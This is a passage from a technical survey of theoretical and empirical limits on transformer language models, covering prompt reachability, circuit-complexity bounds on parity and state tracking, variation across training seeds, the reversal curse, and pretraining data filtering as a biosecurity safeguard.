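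This is compatible with the formula for prefixes. With many vectors in the prefix, the relative shares of the words still cannot change, but the shares of the different prefix vectors can depend on the words, so the prefix can contribute a different average for each input. Petrov and colleagues noticed that these prefix shares stayed nearly constant in the longer prefixes they trained. So a prefix that works may exist even when training does not find it. Such a prefix can also require many vectors, large vectors or a wide network, and Hsu and Lai describe a trade-off among the three.

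### Limits on prompts made of tokens

Only someone who can feed vectors directly into the network can use soft prompts. A user at a keyboard has to choose from a finite list of tokens, which limits what prompts can do, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and each request, prompt and reply is one token long. There are 27 ways to assign a reply to each of the three requests. There are only three possible prompts, so they can select at most three of these assignments. In practice the number may be lower. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different completions.

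Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a general version for "hard" prompts, which are made of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts and about 10^94 possible twenty-token answers. Under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one answer, so for a given request at most about one answer in 10^47 is obtainable. With sampling, if an answer must have a probability of at least 1%, the limit rises only to about 100 in 10^47, because each prompt can give that probability to at most 100 answers. Some answers are therefore out of reach whatever the weights are, and the weights determine which ones. Almost all twenty-token sequences are gibberish, so this does not show that any sensible answer is excluded.

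Yu and colleagues show that if a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives almost the same probability to that answer for every request of the same length that ends in the same token. This happens because softmax spreads attention across all positions. If all the raw scores lie between −3 and 3, a single position among 100,000 gets at most e^6/100,000, or 0.4%, of the attention, so a few words of request make little difference to the output. The prompt length required depends on the transformer, and the theorem does not give it for any real model.

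Yu and colleagues derive a stronger result from this effect. For some sets of requests, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with low error if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the answer's length. The result covers all transformers of the kind they define, including specially built ones, so it seems to conflict with the universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues reply that the settings are quite different and that the universal transformer is a special construction.

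The definitions suggest that the two theorems reach different conclusions about what a transformer can do because they define "transformer" and success differently. The universal transformer uses "hardmax" attention, which attends only to the position with the highest raw score, so one token can stay decisive however long the text becomes. It may also write out its working before the answer, whereas Yu and colleagues measure the probability of the exact answer alone.

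### Which outputs short prompts reach

None of these theorems shows how much a few tokens can change the output of an ordinary trained model. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured this using ideas from control theory, the study of how to steer a machine into a desired state. They hold the weights, greedy decoding and a passage of text fixed, and vary the tokens in front of the passage. The reachable set is every output that some choice of those tokens produces. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of passages and target outputs if at most a fraction ε of the targets are unreachable with k tokens or fewer.

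The experiments used Wikipedia passages and three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, and each target was a single next token. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the token that actually came next in the article was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. Some of the tokens it had rated least likely became its first choice with prompts of four tokens or fewer.

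That last finding matters for claims based on low probabilities. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0009 after one request, the figure applies only to that prompt, and greedy decoding might still choose "Sure" after a different one. Bhargava and colleagues warn that a low probability does not guarantee that an output is unreachable. However, their experiments concern one token at a time, and reaching the first word of a text is much easier than reaching the whole text.

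The percentages are lower bounds on the share of targets that are reachable. Each success is a prompt that produces the target, which proves the target is reachable. In the remaining 3% or 15% of cases, the search found no such prompt, but a longer search might have.

Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect this difficulty to last. They prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one request, one answer and greedy decoding, when the prompt's length is limited in the same way as before. A proposed prompt is easy to check by running the model, but nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that quickly finds a solution or rules one out in every case. Most computer scientists also believe that some cases of these problems have no solution and no short proof of that fact. If so, for some models and answers, "no prompt of this length will produce it" is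 true but has no short proof. Ruling out a token inside the convex hull is easier, because the list of λs proves that no prompt will make greedy decoding choose it.

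## Fixing the architecture and letting the weights vary

The proof that no single perceptron computes exclusive-or covers every setting of the weights. Similar theorems exist for transformers, but they are harder to apply, because a perceptron with two binary inputs has only four cases to get right, while a transformer accepts text of any length.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so mathematically one set of weights gives answers for inputs of ten tokens and of ten billion. An impossibility theorem about a task then means that for every setting of the weights, there is some input on which the answer is wrong. People easily mistake this for the stronger claim that at some particular length, every setting of the weights goes wrong. The first claim can be true when the second is false, because for each length there could be a setting that answers every input of that length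 correctly, even if no single setting does so at all lengths.

### Parity with hard attention

The parity task, which Minsky and Papert studied in simpler networks, is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the right answer, so a system that ignores even one digit will make mistakes.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied transformers that have to answer as soon as they have read the string. He began with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, and proved that no such transformer with a fixed number of layers computes parity for strings of every length.

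The proof sets a few digits to values that attract the attention of the first layer. A head that gives one of these digits its highest possible score attends to no others. Repeating this for each layer leaves most digits free, say 90%, while the output depends on at most c digits. The number c depends on the transformer but not on the length of the string. If c is 50 and a string of 1,000 digits is long enough for the theorem to apply, then 900 digits are free and at least 850 of them have no effect on the output. Changing any one of those 850 changes the right answer but not the transformer's answer.

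Hard attention is enough for some other tasks. For example, a head can check whether a string contains only 1s by looking for a 0, since a single 0 means it doesn't.

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, the softmax kind that language models use. Changing one digit in a string of n digits changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n, so the transformer's output probabilities for odd and even strings get closer together as strings get longer. This limits the transformer's confidence but not its accuracy, because it could still give the right answer a probability of 50.01% every time.

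### A transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that does this. Let n be the number of positions, including a start marker at position 0, and let k be the number of 1s.

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives k/n.
2. Each position i compares k/n with i/n and marks itself if they are equal, so only position k is marked.
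3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

When n is even, the final score is:

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

Here c is a positive constant in the weights. The score is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. With n = 100, c = 1 and an odd k, the score is about 0.00015, which gives "odd" a probability of 0.50004. Chiang and Cholak also programmed this transformer, and it was right on every string they tested, up to length 1,000.

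This transformer doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem about hard attention, because it uses soft attention. It also agrees with his result about confidence, since it counts any probability above one half as an answer. But Chiang and Cholak then raise its confidence with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and can therefore turn a tiny score into a large one. Hahn had assumed that a small change in a vector has only a proportionately small effect later. Rescaling breaks this assumption if it omits the small constant that real software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

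The construction uses the number i/n, which depends on the length of the whole string. That length is unavailable to most positions in a language model, because each position attends only to earlier ones. Two later constructions avoided this problem, but one needed every position to attend to all the others, and the other needed hard attention and layer normalisation without the small constant. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer construction that needs none of these assumptions.

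They also proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity, whatever its weights. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of digits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length. For three digits, the average sensitivity of parity is 3 and that of majority is 1.5, because no single flip changes the majority in 000 or 111, while two of the three possible flips change it in each of the other six strings. Parity's average sensitivity on n digits is n, but for any function a one-layer transformer computes, average sensitivity grows only about as fast as the square root of n. This holds for soft attention, unlimited precision and position codes like i/n, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

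### Threshold circuits

An ordinary transformer with a few layers can compute parity. To find tasks it cannot do, researchers compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each compute 0 or 1 from the outputs of earlier gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a task needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

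TC⁰ is the class of tasks that such a family can do when its depth is the same for every n, its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and each gate is an AND, OR, NOT or threshold gate. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but without threshold gates. Researchers usually also require "uniformity", meaning that a simple program can write out the circuit for any n. Otherwise someone could build the answers to problems that no program can solve into the circuits.

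Parity is in TC⁰. For five digits, five threshold gates test whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. The circuit reverses the outputs of the second and fourth gates, and a final gate outputs 1 if at least three of the five results are 1. If the string has three 1s, the tests give 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which become 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Three of these are 1, so the answer is "odd". If the string has four 1s, the results after the reversals are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the answer is "even". Longer strings need more gates but no more depth.

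In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only do tasks in uniform TC⁰. They assumed "log precision", meaning that the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. In the proof, a fixed-depth circuit does the work of each layer, with threshold gates computing the averages in attention. Stacking these circuits gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still does not depend on the input length. Raising the precision does not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

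Limiting the precision restricts what a transformer can compute. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that with a constant number of bits, transformers can only do tasks in AC⁰, which provably does not include parity. So with the 16 or 32 bits of number formats used in practice, no fixed-depth transformer that answers without intermediate steps can compute parity at every length. Chiang and Cholak's transformer has to distinguish k/n from (k+1)/n, which takes more bits as n grows.

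### What an unproved conjecture adds

Five labelled cups in a row are rearranged by a list of n instructions, such as "swap the first and third". The task is to give their final order. A person would follow the instructions one at a time, and this seems hard to avoid. Many researchers therefore believe that the task is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

The cups task is "complete" for a class called NC¹, which contains every task that circuits can do with two-input gates and a depth that grows as the logarithm of n. Completeness means that simple circuits can translate any task in NC¹ into a cups task. If TC⁰ contained the cups task, it would contain all of NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. So no weights let a log-precision, fixed-depth transformer solve the cups task at every length, unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal derive similar results for harder tasks. For example,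 such transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations unless TC⁰ equals P, the class of tasks that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even this equality is still an open question.

Precision and depth vary from one possible transformer to another, but whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ is a mathematical question with the same answer in every possible world. If the classes differ, adding the conjecture that they do to the base removes no worlds, and the cups task was already impossible without it. If they are the same, adding the conjecture makes the base contradict itself, and every task becomes "impossible". The conjecture therefore affects only what we know about the limit.

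### Writing out intermediate steps

All the limits so far apply to transformers that answer immediately. A language model can instead use chain of thought, writing intermediate tokens before it answers, as the universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues does.

Writing intermediate tokens makes the cups task easy. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the model could use one token for each and write the current order after every instruction. To choose the next token, it needs only the last order and the next instruction, so each step takes the same small amount of work however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that without intermediate tokens, the number of sequential steps is at most the number of layers, but with T intermediate tokens it can rise to T.

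Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how the tasks a transformer can do depend on the number of chain-of-thought tokens it generates. If that number grows in proportion to the input length n, then for every regular language there are weights that recognise it. Regular languages are the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can do by reading the input once from left to right, and they include the cups task. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can do exactly the tasks in P. The proofs that such weights exist assume slightly idealised versions of attention and normalisation. Later work shows that transformers with only about log n tokens stay within TC⁰.

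Chain of thought changes the base but not the architecture. The earlier theorem held fixed that the answer is the next token, and Merrill and Sabharwal had warned that letting a transformer read its own output would violate their assumptions. Giving the final order as the next token and working it out are different acts, and the theorem supports only the claim that the model cannot do the first. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the loop that feeds tokens back is a background condition.

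### Padding and depth

The extra tokens help because they can record the results of earlier steps for later ones to use. Meaningless filler tokens appended to the input can't do this, though they do give the transformer more room to calculate in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with such filler can do exactly the tasks in TC⁰, if the number of filler tokens can grow as any fixed power of n.

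Adding layers allows more steps. For the cups task, a layer can combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, turning eight instructions into four, then two, then one. Each round halves the list, so a million instructions need only 20 rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how to do this for any regular language with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A "looped" transformer can do it with a single set of weights by repeating a block of layers more times for longer inputs.

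The next table shows which changes make the cups task possible at every length. The baseline is a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and no extra tokens. Each "no" assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

| Change | Do suitable weights exist? |
|---|---|
| Precision beyond log n bits | No |
| Width that grows as a power of n | No |
| Padding that grows as a power of n | No |
| About log n intermediate tokens | No |
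| About n intermediate tokens | Yes |
| Depth that grows as log n | Yes |

The type of attention mattered a great deal for parity, but it matters less once padding is available. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compares soft attention with a form of hard attention that averages over tied positions. Provided each position has enough bits to record where it is, padded transformers with either type of attention can solve the same problems, and making them wider doesn't let them solve more. They can solve the problems in AC⁰ with constant precision and those in TC⁰ with growing precision, and more depth extends both classes.

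If another widely believed conjecture is true, even transformers whose depth grows as log n cannot solve systems of linear equations of every size. Some transformers can solve them all if given enough intermediate tokens.

### From all lengths to one model

If an architecture cannot do a task, no model with that architecture can. For a particular language model, these theorems therefore show only that the model, answering at once, goes wrong on some list of cup-tracking instructions. They do not give the length of that list. Every real model has a context window, the longest input it accepts, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. If a model with that window first goes wrong at a million instructions, every list it gets wrong is too long for it to accept.

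Hahn notes that for any maximum length N, someone can construct a transformer that is perfect on every shorter input, so his theorem implies only that the number of layers or heads, or the size of the weights, must increase with N.

The depth formula, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, guarantees that suitable weights exist for lengths n up to 64 in a transformer with 32 layers, the depth of some small language models, and up to 262,144 in one with 80 layers. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 in their introduction, but those figures leave out the rounding.) The formula does not show that a 32-layer transformer fails on 65 instructions, because a better construction might need fewer layers.

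A "can" result may depend on resources that a real model lacks, as the same paper's result on graph connectivity shows. The task is to decide whether a network of points and links has a path between two given points. By the paper's formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But the construction also uses n³ padding tokens, where n is the number of points. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points, more than eight times the 256,000-token window, and about 10^28 tokens for 2.1 billion points. So this proof does not show that a real 32-layer model could handle 128 points, even with ideal weights.

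Two other facts in the base, that the model answers immediately and that the network does all the calculation itself, often don't hold in practice. Many current models write at length before they answer. A model that can run programs can also find the parity of a string by writing one line of code that counts the 1s. The theorem about the network is still true, but it does not apply to the network and the computer that runs the code together.

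The theorems are also about perfect performance. A transformer that gives the right order for all but one list in a billion does not solve the cups task in their sense, though most people would say it can do the task. Merrill and Sabharwal add that such results often extend to approximate solutions, but only for tasks that have also been proved hard to approximate.

### What the theorems predict

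The best reply to these doubts is that the theorems are meant to predict how resources must grow as inputs get longer, not the length at which a particular model fails. If a model that answers immediately does well on short lists of instructions and badly on long ones, making it wider should help very little, while adding layers or letting it write out its steps should help a lot.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the first part of this by training transformers on a version of the cups task that uses 60 of the 120 rearrangements. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 instructions, and recorded the longest list at which each model was still at least 95% accurate. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Taking the best training run for each size, they fitted these formulas, where d is the number of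 layers and w the width:

- d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8
- n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Going from 6 layers to 24 raises the length from about 23 to about 313 under the first formula. Making a 6-layer model eight times as wide raises it only from about 9 to about 30 under the second. If the second formula held far outside the tested range, a 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to reach 313.

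This is good evidence for the predicted pattern, though it comes from only seven depths and four widths on one task. It does not confirm the exact number of layers. For 313 instructions, the construction in the proof uses 41 layers, while the fitted formula gives 24. The trained models evidently needed fewer layers than the construction, at least to reach 95% accuracy, so treating the proof's formula as a minimum would have led to the false conclusion that they could not do the task.

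The prediction also depends on training finding weights that work, which it often fails to do for parity. Chiang and Cholak wrote down suitable weights by hand, but the transformers they trained did not learn the task.

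## Fixing the training data and letting the training run vary

The theorems about architecture concern only whether suitable weights exist, so Chiang and Cholak's failure to train a transformer on parity doesn't contradict them. Whether training produces such weights depends on the data, the training algorithm and the random choices made in each run. If we hold the data and the algorithm fixed and let the random choices vary, a policy "had to" turn out a certain way when every possible run produces a policy like that. The architecture "cannot learn" a function from those data when no possible run produces a network that computes it.

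Taken strictly, "cannot learn" is rarely true of a function that the architecture can express. Many training programs draw the starting weights from a bell curve, so every region of possible weights has some probability, however small. A run could therefore start with weights that already compute the function, and training might leave them unchanged, as it did in the perceptron's second run. People who say that a transformer "cannot learn" parity usually mean that successful runs are extremely rare. To support that claim, they have to repeat the training many times or explain why the right weights are so hard to reach.

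### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT in 100 separate runs. BERT is a transformer that had already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tuning continued its training on the narrower task of deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs used the same examples, from a dataset called MNLI, and the same initial BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

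On new sentences from MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Every model got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples right and the same 526 wrong. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on it will wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. For the five kinds of sentence pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the accuracies were:

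| First sentence → second sentence (not implied) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
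| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

If we hold BERT's initial weights, the MNLI examples and the fine-tuning procedure fixed, it is reasonable to say that a model had to score about 84% on MNLI. It would be false to say that it had to fail when the subject and object swap places, because at least one run produced a model that got about two-thirds of those cases right, compared with 50% for guessing.

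The passive sentences come closest to a real "cannot", since no model got more than 4% of them right. But 100 failures do not show that success is impossible. If 3% of all possible runs produced a model that handled passives well, a sample of 100 runs would include none of them about 5% of the time.

With the training distribution fixed, the MNLI test measures how models behave on inputs from that distribution, and the results barely depend on the run. HANS uses sentences of a kind that the same training data hardly covered, much as the perceptron's three examples left out (1,0). A company that trained one such model and tested it only on MNLI could not tell which of the 100 it had.

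Juneja and colleagues later showed that the models that did well on the word-overlap sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. In the landscape, each location is a setting of the weights, and the height there is the loss. McCoy and colleagues had suspected something similar, suggesting that many low points fit the training examples equally well, so that small accidents decide where a run ends up.

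Some differences in score between runs arise only because the test happens to contain questions that suit one model better than another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on the whole distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. The choice of test questions can't explain the HANS results, where the range was as wide as 72 points.

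### Repeating the whole of training

McCoy and colleagues fixed BERT's initial weights, and they guessed that repeating the pretraining, the long first stage on general text, would make the models vary even more. Repeating it is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Training followed a highly consistent course across seeds, although a few runs were outliers.

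That consistency concerns broad measures such as test scores and the stages that training passes through. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used a finer measure, the difference between the probabilities that two runs assign to the next token. The runs first grew more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest did not reconverge at all. The runs also agreed more on common words and grammatical words like "of" than on rare words and words that carry more content. So it is safer to claim that a model had to put "of" after "in spite" than that it had to give a particular surname.

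Two studies show that conclusions drawn from a single training run can be misleading. Both test "pre-pretraining", which means training a model briefly on artificial strings, such as patterns of brackets, before it sees ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the method raised the average score on a group of tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), the method was less consistent. Across three runs of the same setup, it often helped in one run and hurt in another, though one setup for the 154-million-weight models gave a consistent benefit. A researcher with a single run could have concluded that the method "cannot" improve a model when a different seed would have shown an improvement.

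These studies, which hold the training data fixed and let the weights vary, suggest that the data and the algorithm largely determine a model's average performance but leave many particular answers open. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest commercial models. Fehlauer's results give some reason to expect more agreement as models grow, but they don't show that agreement extends to inputs unlike the training data, where the copies of BERT differed most.

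### Why parity is hard to learn

Training runs rarely find a lasting solution to parity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue that this is because transformers that compute parity on long strings occupy very narrow minima in the loss landscape, so a transformer fails if training ends anywhere except the exact minimum.

Let T_θ(x) be the output of a transformer with weights θ on a string x, where 1 means an even number of 1s and −1 means an odd number. To measure how narrow a pit is, Hahn and Rofin add a random change Δ of size ρ to the weights and see how much the output moves:

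sharpness = the average of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))² over all strings x of length n and all directions of Δ

Their main theorem relates sharpness to average sensitivity (how many single-digit flips change the answer, on average). Suppose the transformer's width is more than 12 times its number of layers, which is true of most language models, and its outputs are always 1 or −1. Then for long strings and small changes, sharpness is at least about

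(average sensitivity) / n

minus a term that becomes tiny as the transformer gets wider. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, so the bound is close to 1. A transformer that ignored the string and always output 0 would also differ from the right answers by exactly 1 on this measure. So a random nudge to the weights does about as much damage as forgetting the task. The majority function has an average sensitivity that grows only as √n, and √n/n shrinks to zero, so the theorem sets no useful limit there.

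At any one string length, a small enough nudge leaves the answers almost unaffected. But the theorem implies that any fixed nudge, however small, will typically ruin the answers once strings are long enough.

The proof depends on layer normalisation, which Chiang and Cholak used to enlarge their transformer's tiny scores. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of how spread out its numbers are, so a very small spread greatly magnifies the effect of a single digit. If the weights stay the same size, the magnification has to grow with the string's length. But a random change to the weights adds some spread, so the divisor is no longer small. The magnification then drops sharply, and the transformer stops responding to single digits.

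Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that a small change to one number in their hand-built transformer greatly increased its loss. They suspected that ordinary training could not reach such a solution. Hahn and Rofin show that every transformer that computes parity on long strings must have this fragility.

To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on four functions, which were parity, majority, the first digit and the mean of the digits. Each run used random strings of one length, from 4 to 30 digits, and they repeated each training 10 times. For parity, sharpness rose steadily by about 0.05 per digit and was near 1 at about 30 digits. It rose by 0.0018 per digit for majority and hardly changed for the other two. In 39 successful runs on strings of 25 digits, the loss stayed high before suddenly falling to zero. Sharpness jumped at the same moment, as one would expect if training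 had entered a narrow minimum.

These transformers did learn parity, at least for strings of 25 digits, so "Transformers cannot learn parity" is false if the base contains this architecture and random strings of that length. The claim is much more plausible for strings of several hundred digits, where Hahn and Rofin found comparable training infeasible, or if the transformer has to handle strings far longer than those in its training data. We can't tell from the experiments how often training fails, because the researchers discarded the runs that did not converge. They also note that the theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it, and that it covers encoders, in which every position can attend to all others, rather than the decoders used in most language models.

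Changing what the training data contain can remove the difficulty. Hahn and Rofin trained another transformer to write the parity of the digits so far at every step. For the string 1011, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means "odd". Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, so flipping most of the digits doesn't affect that step. Sharpness stayed low even at around 300 digits.

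The theory also bears on how a transformer handles inputs left out of its training. Hahn and Rofin took random functions of 10 binary digits, which have 1,024 possible inputs, and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. On the remaining inputs, the transformers tended to behave like functions less sensitive than the true one. Many functions fit the training examples, just as two perceptrons could fit the same three examples and disagree about (1,0). Fixing the data therefore does not determine the answers on other inputs, but it makes some answers much more likely than others.

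### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is a failure that does not seem to depend on the seed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to answer questions that give B and ask for A. They invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them before. Some sentences gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others gave the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne").

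The training set had 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 that appeared in both orders in separate documents. This last group was there to teach the models that facts can be turned around. The researchers wrote each fact in 30 ways per order, which made 3,600 documents, and used them to fine-tune several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They then asked about the one-directional facts in new wordings, with greedy decoding. The largest model gave these results, averaged over wordings and seeds:

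| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A low score under greedy decoding might hide partial learning, so the researchers also checked the probabilities. In all 12 runs, three for each of four model sizes, the models given a description assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. In 11 of the 12, the right name had a slightly lower average score.

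The researchers tested 20 combinations of two training settings on the smallest GPT-3, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama model, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. None of these changes helped the models reverse facts they had learned in training. But when the prompt contained "A is B" and three worked examples, the three larger GPT-3 models produced the reverse every time, and the smallest did so 100% of the time in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

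The "cannot" therefore applies to facts that the model sees only in training and only in one order. The claim holds the data fixed, lets the training run vary, and covers questions that did not appear in that form in the data. It is false if we fix only GPT-3's weights and allow any prompt, because the prompt can state the fact.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result like this is hard to prove, since some untried setup might avoid the failure. They suggest that it occurs because standard training adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A, but not to make A more probable after B, even though a person would see that the two go together.

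If this is right, the training objective belongs in the base along with the data, and changing the objective should change the result. There is good evidence that it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, with GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks.

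Reverse training adds new strings of tokens but no new facts. These models learned to reverse the facts from the same data only if "the data" means the facts stated in the documents. If it means the exact strings, the models had different data, and their success does not contradict the original "cannot".

### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Berglund's test of prompts put the relevant fact directly in the prompt, which makes the comparison with training a little unfair. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made it fairer by giving the model the same material both ways. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the whole set in its prompt (only an eighth of it for the largest sets). They then scored the model on which of several possible answers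 it assigned the highest probability.

On Berglund's celebrities, the model was nearly perfect on reversals when the documents were in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning. Guessing would have done better, since there were only four names to choose from. The fine-tuned model always preferred a wrong name that had come at the end of a training sentence. Fine-tuning had taught it a habit that made it less accurate than it was before, when it was near chance.

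The gap was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built an imaginary world of 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but with nonsense names, and described it in 2,200 short documents. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this test. The researchers suggest that related facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles to birds. When the only fact about a category in the training data was which larger group it belonged to, the model did poorly on questions about that category by either method.

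Their remedy uses the stronger way of learning to improve the weaker one. Before fine-tuning, they prompt a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of the documents, along with conclusions that follow from combining several of them. They then fine-tune on the documents and this added text together. On the celebrity reversals, accuracy rose from near zero to about the level the model had reached with the documents in its prompt. On some other tests, accuracy was higher than with the documents in the prompt.

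The added text changes the data, so this does not refute the claim that the model cannot learn the reversals from the original sentences by ordinary fine-tuning. But the added text came entirely from the original documents and a language model, so no person had to supply the missing answers. The "cannot" is false if the base fixes only the documents a company starts with and lets the company process them as it likes before training.

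Models can't always do more with a text in the prompt than with the same text in training. In a smaller version of Gemini, learning from the prompt was worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammars. Fine-tuning was better on new strings from the training distribution, and the two were equally good on strings from outside it. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested conclusions that the documents implied but did not state, so the results can both be right.

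### Models trained on filtered data

Developers can deliberately make a "cannot" true by leaving information out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They wanted a method suited to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They used a public set of questions on related biology, which experts had written as a harmless substitute for truly dangerous information.

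The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage. A milder version ran the flagged documents in the final stage through a small classifier and kept those it classified as safe. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the unfiltered data.

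Testing whether a model lacks this knowledge was difficult because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option questions, where chance is 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their performance on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss.

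The study then changed what the model had to work with:

| What the tester supplies | Result for the filtered models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Much worse than the unfiltered model |
| The question and a passage containing the answer | Good performance |
| The question, after up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject | Still resistant |
| Both the further training and the passage | Good performance |

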